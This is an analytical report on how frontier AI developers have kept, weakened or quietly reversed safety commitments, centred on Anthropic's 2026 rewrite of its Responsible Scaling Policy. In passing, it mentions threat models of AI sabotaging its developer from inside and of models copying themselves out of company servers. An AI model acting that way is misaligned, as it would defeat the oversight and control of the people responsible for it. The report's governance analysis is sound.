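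Some of this is demanding, and logging is a good way to address the danger that people will lose track of research done by AI. But several items are research goals that Anthropic could pursue for years without clearly failing. Meeting the threshold also brings Anthropic closer to triggering the RSP's two conditional duties to delay, but those depend on what Anthropic knows about its competitors. In the same filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" of its finding.

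Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models in November, as Eadicicco reported, though the threshold did not by itself require that. The pause was probably voluntary, like OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, unless Anthropic judged that it had a clear lead or that every close competitor was being careful. Depending on how long the pause lasts, it may be the most expensive step Anthropic has taken in response to its models' abilities.

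Most of the criticism was about secrecy. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Zinner adds that the November filing did not specify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expected from them, or when it expected it. The finding was hard to assess because it was based on forecasts that Anthropic had redacted.

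Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa reports that McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Withholding details that could speed up other laboratories makes sense if the worry is that AI research is accelerating dangerously, but it also protects Anthropic's business. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material would help a competitor.

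In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wanted fewer redactions but would accept them if that was the only way to get the assessment, and he praised Anthropic for allowing it. He also endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full evidence. That seems a good compromise, since legislators could see the forecasts without Anthropic revealing them to its competitors.

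### Scores for the White House and Seoul commitments

These few cases come from only two companies, both of which take safety policies more seriously than most. Studies of voluntary commitments cover more developers in less depth. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight White House commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over 50%.

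The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%. The study could give credit only for what companies had made public, so some of the eleven may have had good but undisclosed security. That is a fair way to assess a public promise, but a low score doesn't prove that a company broke it.

One Seoul commitment, to publish a safety framework, is easier to check, and six signatories still hadn't met it in December 2025. Stelling and colleagues scored the quality of the published frameworks and gave none more than 35%. Neither figure measures whether companies kept the most important Seoul promise, which was not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. To measure that, a researcher would need to know which models had come close to a threshold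 and what the company had done about it.

Scores based on public documents would not have reflected Anthropic's classifier gap either. In the spring of 2026, a researcher checking whether Anthropic had filters against biological weapons would have found a published policy, a detailed description of the filters and a recent Risk Report, all good reason to give the company full marks.

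## How commitments have been weakened

A developer that expects a threshold to be burdensome can rewrite the rule before a model reaches it. Anthropic did this on 24 February 2026, when it removed the promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI, Google and xAI have also dropped commitments or missed deadlines, usually with less explanation.

### What Anthropic changed

In the 2023 RSP, Anthropic wrote "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build them outpaced its safety procedures. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic later described the RSP as a public promise not to train or release potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In version 3.0, Anthropic instead lists practices it thinks every frontier developer should follow, but adds that "we cannot commit to following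 them unilaterally".

| What Anthropic did | Commitments |
|---|---|
| Dropped | Pausing if it can't keep risks acceptable; specifying safeguards two levels ahead; making an "affirmative case" for safety once a model can do a junior researcher's job |
| Turned into recommendations for the whole industry | Security that can stop state-backed thieves; a strong argument that the most capable models won't cause a catastrophe |
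| Kept | The ASL-3 protections already in use; the Responsible Scaling Officer; channels for staff to report violations |
| Added | Risk Reports; the Frontier Safety Roadmap; outside review in some circumstances; promises that depend on competitors; a threshold for sabotage by AI |

Anthropic gave up a constraint on its later decisions without switching off any existing safeguard. The change soon mattered. The 2025 RSP had a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI development, and people generally understood that a model at that level would need protection from state-backed hackers. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, saw no plausible way to provide that protection within two years without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting models so tightly that the effect would be similar.

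On 10 November 2026, less than nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the current version of this threshold. The two versions aren't identical, and Anthropic had never fully defined the old one's safeguards. But under the old text, the company would probably have had to stop, use its escape clause, or change the policy when everyone could see which decision the change was for.

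### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argued that if a careful developer paused alone, careless ones would set the pace of development. It also described three problems with the old policy. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so a crossing did little to persuade other companies or governments to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And the higher safety levels might require safeguards that no company could build alone.

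To illustrate the last problem, Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which ranks security from level 1 to level 5. RAND considers level 5, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible". But Williams and Freund equate the next security standard in the old RSP with RAND's level 4. The example therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's next standard was impossible to meet, although Karnofsky thought the company couldn't meet it in time without pausing.

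Anthropic says it could have kept the policy's old structure by defining the higher levels so loosely that it would easily comply. It decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Outsiders would have found loose definitions much harder to notice than a rewrite.

Karnofsky also argued that automatic pauses discourage honest assessments. If a finding triggers a pause that the company's leaders think would be disastrous, the people who assess the model are under constant pressure to conclude that it is below the threshold or that the safeguards are good enough. Risk Reports don't trigger an automatic pause, so the people who write them can describe the risk as they see it. Anthropic's disclosure in November fits this argument, since the company declared that a threshold had been crossed once doing so no longer threatened to stop its work. But a declaration with few consequences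 for the developer also gives the public less protection.

He had also concluded that a safety policy works best when its goals are ambitious but achievable. He thought the old RSP had succeeded with the filters against biological weapons. Anthropic needed cooperation from many departments with other priorities to build and run them, and the policy gave those departments a shared requirement. He thought the goal of keeping out state-backed hackers was too hard to achieve to have the same effect, and could divert effort from more useful work.

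The Roadmap is meant to set achievable goals, and it has had some success. In February, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all participants in its bug-bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bug bounties that ran from April to September. This is good evidence that the Roadmap gets work done, but weaker evidence that it makes Anthropic do anything it would rather avoid, because the company set the goal and graded the result itself.

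Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later wrote the Carnegie Endowment's primer on if-then commitments. He hoped from the beginning that governments would turn companies' voluntary practices into law, and says a voluntary pause was never a main goal. By 2026 he saw very little political will for rules strict enough to keep the risks low. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators.

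Governments had taken some action, however, and Anthropic had already signed Europe's Code of Practice. The Code lets developers choose their own criteria for acceptable risk, so it is a poor substitute for a promise to pause, but it gave Anthropic something to build on.

Williams and Freund argue that if the main problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since done more to support regulation. In June it proposed that governments have the power to block risky models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*), and in November Amodei outlined a federal law to control the pace of development.

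### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

The old RSP always allowed amendments, so changing it did not violate its text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME, "I don't think we're making any kind of U-turn." Critics still thought Anthropic had broken a promise, because of how its staff had talked about the policy.

Mowshowitz collects much of the evidence in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Oliver Habryka, who runs a nonprofit that hosts discussions among AI safety researchers, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the Responsible Scaling Policy would hold them to their commitments even if they later wanted to abandon them. Some, he says, told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers.

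Mowshowitz also quotes an older exchange between a critic and Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic. The critic complained that the RSP didn't make clear when the company would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy.

After the rewrite, Hubinger explained that he had meant only that the policy specified where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. This is a fair answer to that complaint. But he had also predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force Anthropic to pause, which makes sense only if he expected the company to keep them when they became inconvenient. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and the market probability was about zero by April 2026.

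Critics also said people had relied on the promise, for example in deciding where to work. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argued that Anthropic had used the promise to recruit people who cared about safety, to dismiss critics, and to promote voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict rules.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded part of this. Thomas thought the RSP had "definitely played some role" in recruitment, though less than the company's talk of not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. Thomas wrote that the first version's text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound much firmer than they turned out to be, called this "pretty poor judgement", and accepted a share of the blame. Because Thomas works for Anthropic and supports the new policy, this is some of the best evidence that the critics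 had not simply misread the old one.

Thomas disagreed with Ó hÉigeartaigh about regulation, arguing that the early commitments were meant to make similar laws more likely by first showing that the commitments worked at a company. If they worked badly, they would not yet have been written into law.

Karnofsky accepted that some people had probably relied on the promise, but was surprised by how few details they gave about who had promised what, and who had made important plans because of it. Nobody seems to have counted how many people relied on it. But a former job applicant has little reason to publish such a story, so the shortage of examples is only weak evidence that few exist.

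### Whether it was ever a commitment

A more basic objection is that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the terms whenever it likes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, said he had never trusted the RSP.

Karnofsky replied that revising the policy was much harder than that. He had started pushing for the change in February 2025, and it took a year of work. Thomas says employees were discussing a similar change as early as January 2025, and that similar drafts were widely available to them for at least three months before publication.

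The process was evidently slow inside Anthropic, but the company announced the new policy only on the day it took effect. In the meantime, it published two editions of the RSP, in March and May 2025, that still contained the promise to pause. Someone who joined Anthropic that summer because of the promise could not have known from the published text that a senior adviser was working to remove it. Anthropic could have avoided much of this complaint by publishing a draft, or at least by saying that it was reconsidering the promise.

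The two sides disagreed less about whether to abandon the old policy. Mowshowitz writes that essentially nobody wanted Anthropic to keep its commitments just because it had made them, even if that led to a senseless pause. Habryka thought the old RSP was unworkable and Anthropic was right to drop it, but that people should still hold the company accountable for breaking its word. That position is coherent because a company can have good reasons to break a promise and still deserve less trust when it makes another.

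Some of Anthropic's staff wanted more attention on the new policy itself. Sam Bowman, a researcher, admitted the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be, but argued the new commitments still had some force because outsiders could verify more of them. Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on public risk reporting but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single event causes alarm.

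Williams and Freund's first reaction to the rewrite was "rather negative", mainly because they thought that without the promise Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive as they studied it, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause, the escape clause had always made the promise conditional, and the Risk Reports offered information that no other company published in a structured way.

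They compared whether Anthropic should keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause when necessary, or drop it openly and explain why. They preferred the last option, partly because the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

Anthropic had other choices, however. It could have announced the new policy several months before it took effect, or waited to introduce it until it needed the escape clause. Karnofsky leaned against waiting but didn't think it would obviously have been wrong. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on competitors, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals or a board vote before releasing models above a certain capability. Those promises would have burdened Anthropic much less than a pause.

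### What the revision cost Anthropic

The policy change most clearly damaged the credibility of Anthropic's future promises. When Thomas wrote that under the new policy the company was "committed" to reporting on its internal models, Habryka objected to the word and suggested "intending". Mowshowitz doesn't want Anthropic to use the word again without a real commitment behind it. When informed readers discount what a company says, it has a harder time persuading competitors to match its restraint or governments to trust its warnings.

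The size of the loss is much harder to estimate. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in the months before December 2026. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares started trading, and a former employee who had resigned over safety spoke to them. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety announced that it had joined a coalition of critics in signing a statement against the company.

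These critics objected mainly to Anthropic's attempt to build AI that improves itself, so the rewrite may have caused little of the criticism. The two complaints overlap, though, because the old promise might have required Anthropic to stop at about this point.

Anthropic's share sale in November succeeded after it broke the promise, but nobody can observe what investors would have paid if it had kept the promise, so the sale doesn't show that breaking it didn't hurt the company. Investors may even have paid more because the company was freer to continue. The people whose trust it lost were mostly researchers, officials and other developers, who don't set the share price.

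Outsiders also can't tell from Anthropic's choice how much the revision hurt the company. In the earlier model, a company revises a promise openly when doing so hurts it less than keeping the promise would. Karnofsky thought that keeping this promise could mean a pause of several years, so revising it could have been extremely harmful to Anthropic and still looked like the better option.

Since the rewrite, Anthropic has voluntarily held models back. In October, Amodei defended the company's record by citing, among other decisions, its four-month hold on its Mythos model (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). On 30 November, he announced a delay of at least six weeks to the next model. Nolan describes this as a delay to the model's training, while Johnson describes a delay to its release (2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic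 may extend the delay in January and is moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that investors will punish any company that slows down alone. It also doesn't show how they would react to a pause of several years. In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Six weeks is probably too short to settle whether he was.

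The November announcement also shows that Anthropic now separates what it does alone from what it wants every developer to do. Amodei proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a wait of 14 days.

### Changes that attracted less attention

The table lists nine other cases. A reversal is quiet if the developer neither identified nor explained the change. "Disputed" means people disagree about whether the developer broke its commitment.

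| Date and developer | Before | After | Notice | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024, OpenAI | A fifth of its existing computing power for alignment research over four years | OpenAI dissolved the team that was to use it | No public accounting at the time | Disputed |
| October 2024, Anthropic | "Containment", which covered models escaping as well as thieves stealing them | Security against theft | Not in the change log | Quiet reversal |
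| February 2025, Google | No AI for weapons | No list of forbidden uses | New principles, but no mention of the deletion | Quiet reversal |
| March 2025, Anthropic | Define tests for the next safety level before developing models at the current one | Reconsider all thresholds when upgrading safeguards | Explained in the change log | Open revision |
| March 2025, Google | Report publicly on significant new models | Gemini 2.5 Pro came out weeks before its safety report | None at launch | Disputed |
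| April 2025, OpenAI | Persuasion is one of four tracked dangers | OpenAI handles it outside the framework | Explained in the new framework | Open revision |
| May 2025, xAI | Finish its draft safety policy within three months | Published in August | None when the deadline passed | Missed deadline |
| May 2025, Anthropic | Security standard excludes only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | Excludes all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | Announced as a "minor revision" | Open revision |
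| February 2026, Anthropic | Covers radiological and nuclear weapons, and keeps cyberattacks under assessment | Covers neither | No explanation | Quiet reversal |

Anthropic had promised to define its next safety level in advance. This mattered because it was meant to keep Anthropic from reaching a dangerous level before deciding what would make it stop again. Hubinger had cited the promise as one reason to take Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy seriously. Anthropic dropped the promise on 31 March 2025, 52 days before it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards.

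In the change log, Anthropic explained that the earlier promise added needless complexity because thresholds don't naturally fall into discrete levels. But on its updates page, Anthropic called the revision "minor updates" and mentioned only the new promise to reconsider thresholds, not the one it replaced. Anthropic therefore disclosed the replacement, but only to people who read the change log. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a 2025 post, criticised the company for its less conspicuous changes.

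Anthropic gave a fuller explanation for its May 2025 change to how its security standard treats insiders. The biological threat it had in mind depended on many people using a model without safeguards. It thought they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak that works on almost any request than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights. With automated research, it worried that AI would sabotage the company from inside, which doesn't require stealing the weights.

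The argument about theft is incomplete, because one thief could publish the weights and give everyone a model without safeguards. Anthropic may still have been right that this was unlikely.

*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the October 2024 version of the policy, reports that Anthropic stopped addressing the risk that a model might copy itself out of the company's servers. This made little practical difference, since the old policy had hardly dealt with the risk at ASL-3. Anthropic's change log for that version describes several other security changes but not this one.

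Williams and Freund found the February 2026 deletions. They suggest that Anthropic may have decided that radiological, nuclear and cyber risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe on the scale the new policy covers. Within six months of the deletions, OpenAI was restricting work on a model because of its cyberattack capabilities. Cyberattacks had never been a full category in the RSP, so Anthropic gave up less there than it might appear from the table. Even so, an openly announced rewrite can contain quiet reversals, and the argument about the pause probably drew attention away from these.

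**OpenAI and persuasion.** OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework covered AI that could persuade people to change their beliefs or act on them. In 2024 its GPT-4o model scored medium in this category, one level below the score that would have blocked its release. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said openly that it would handle persuasion in other ways, including through its rules for users. Those rules may deter a political campaign from misusing a model, but they don't stop OpenAI from releasing a highly persuasive model.

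OpenAI has since restored part of the commitment by including risk tiers for harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework. But if the Midas Project is right that OpenAI's later safety reports assigned no tiers, OpenAI has not yet put them into practice.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. Both leaders of the new team doing this research left in May 2024. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported that OpenAI had never provided the promised share.

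The wording makes it hard to tell whether OpenAI broke its commitment. OpenAI did not say how it would count the 20% or how much it would provide each year, and the four years don't end until July 2027, so it could in theory still catch up. If it had promised a fixed amount each quarter and published the figures, outsiders could have seen within months whether the team was getting its share.

**Google's AI principles.** In 2018 Google published a list of AI uses it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms. It replaced the list on 4 February 2025. Google argued in its announcement that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. It did not mention that it had dropped the pledge on weapons, but reporters who compared the old and new pages quickly noticed. Although the pledge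 was never part of a frontier safety framework, its removal shows that a company can publish its general reasons for a change and still leave readers to discover the change themselves.

The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro was about when Google should have published its safety report. In 2023 Google had promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models, but it had not said how soon. It released the model in March 2025, and its first safety report, in April, was light on details, according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. Google said in its defence that the first release was experimental. But many people could already use the model, so calling it experimental did little to help anyone who wanted to know about its risks.

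xAI's case is the easiest to judge because the company set a date. It published a draft policy in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months. In May, the Midas Project pointed out that the deadline had passed, which it could show without access to xAI's models or staff. xAI published the revised policy in August.

By contrast, a developer can cut back its safety work without changing any published promise. The same post cites a Financial Times report from April 2025 that OpenAI had reduced the time for safety testing from months to days. OpenAI's framework required tests but did not say how long testers should have, so shortening them would break no time requirement and leave no edit for a watchdog to find.
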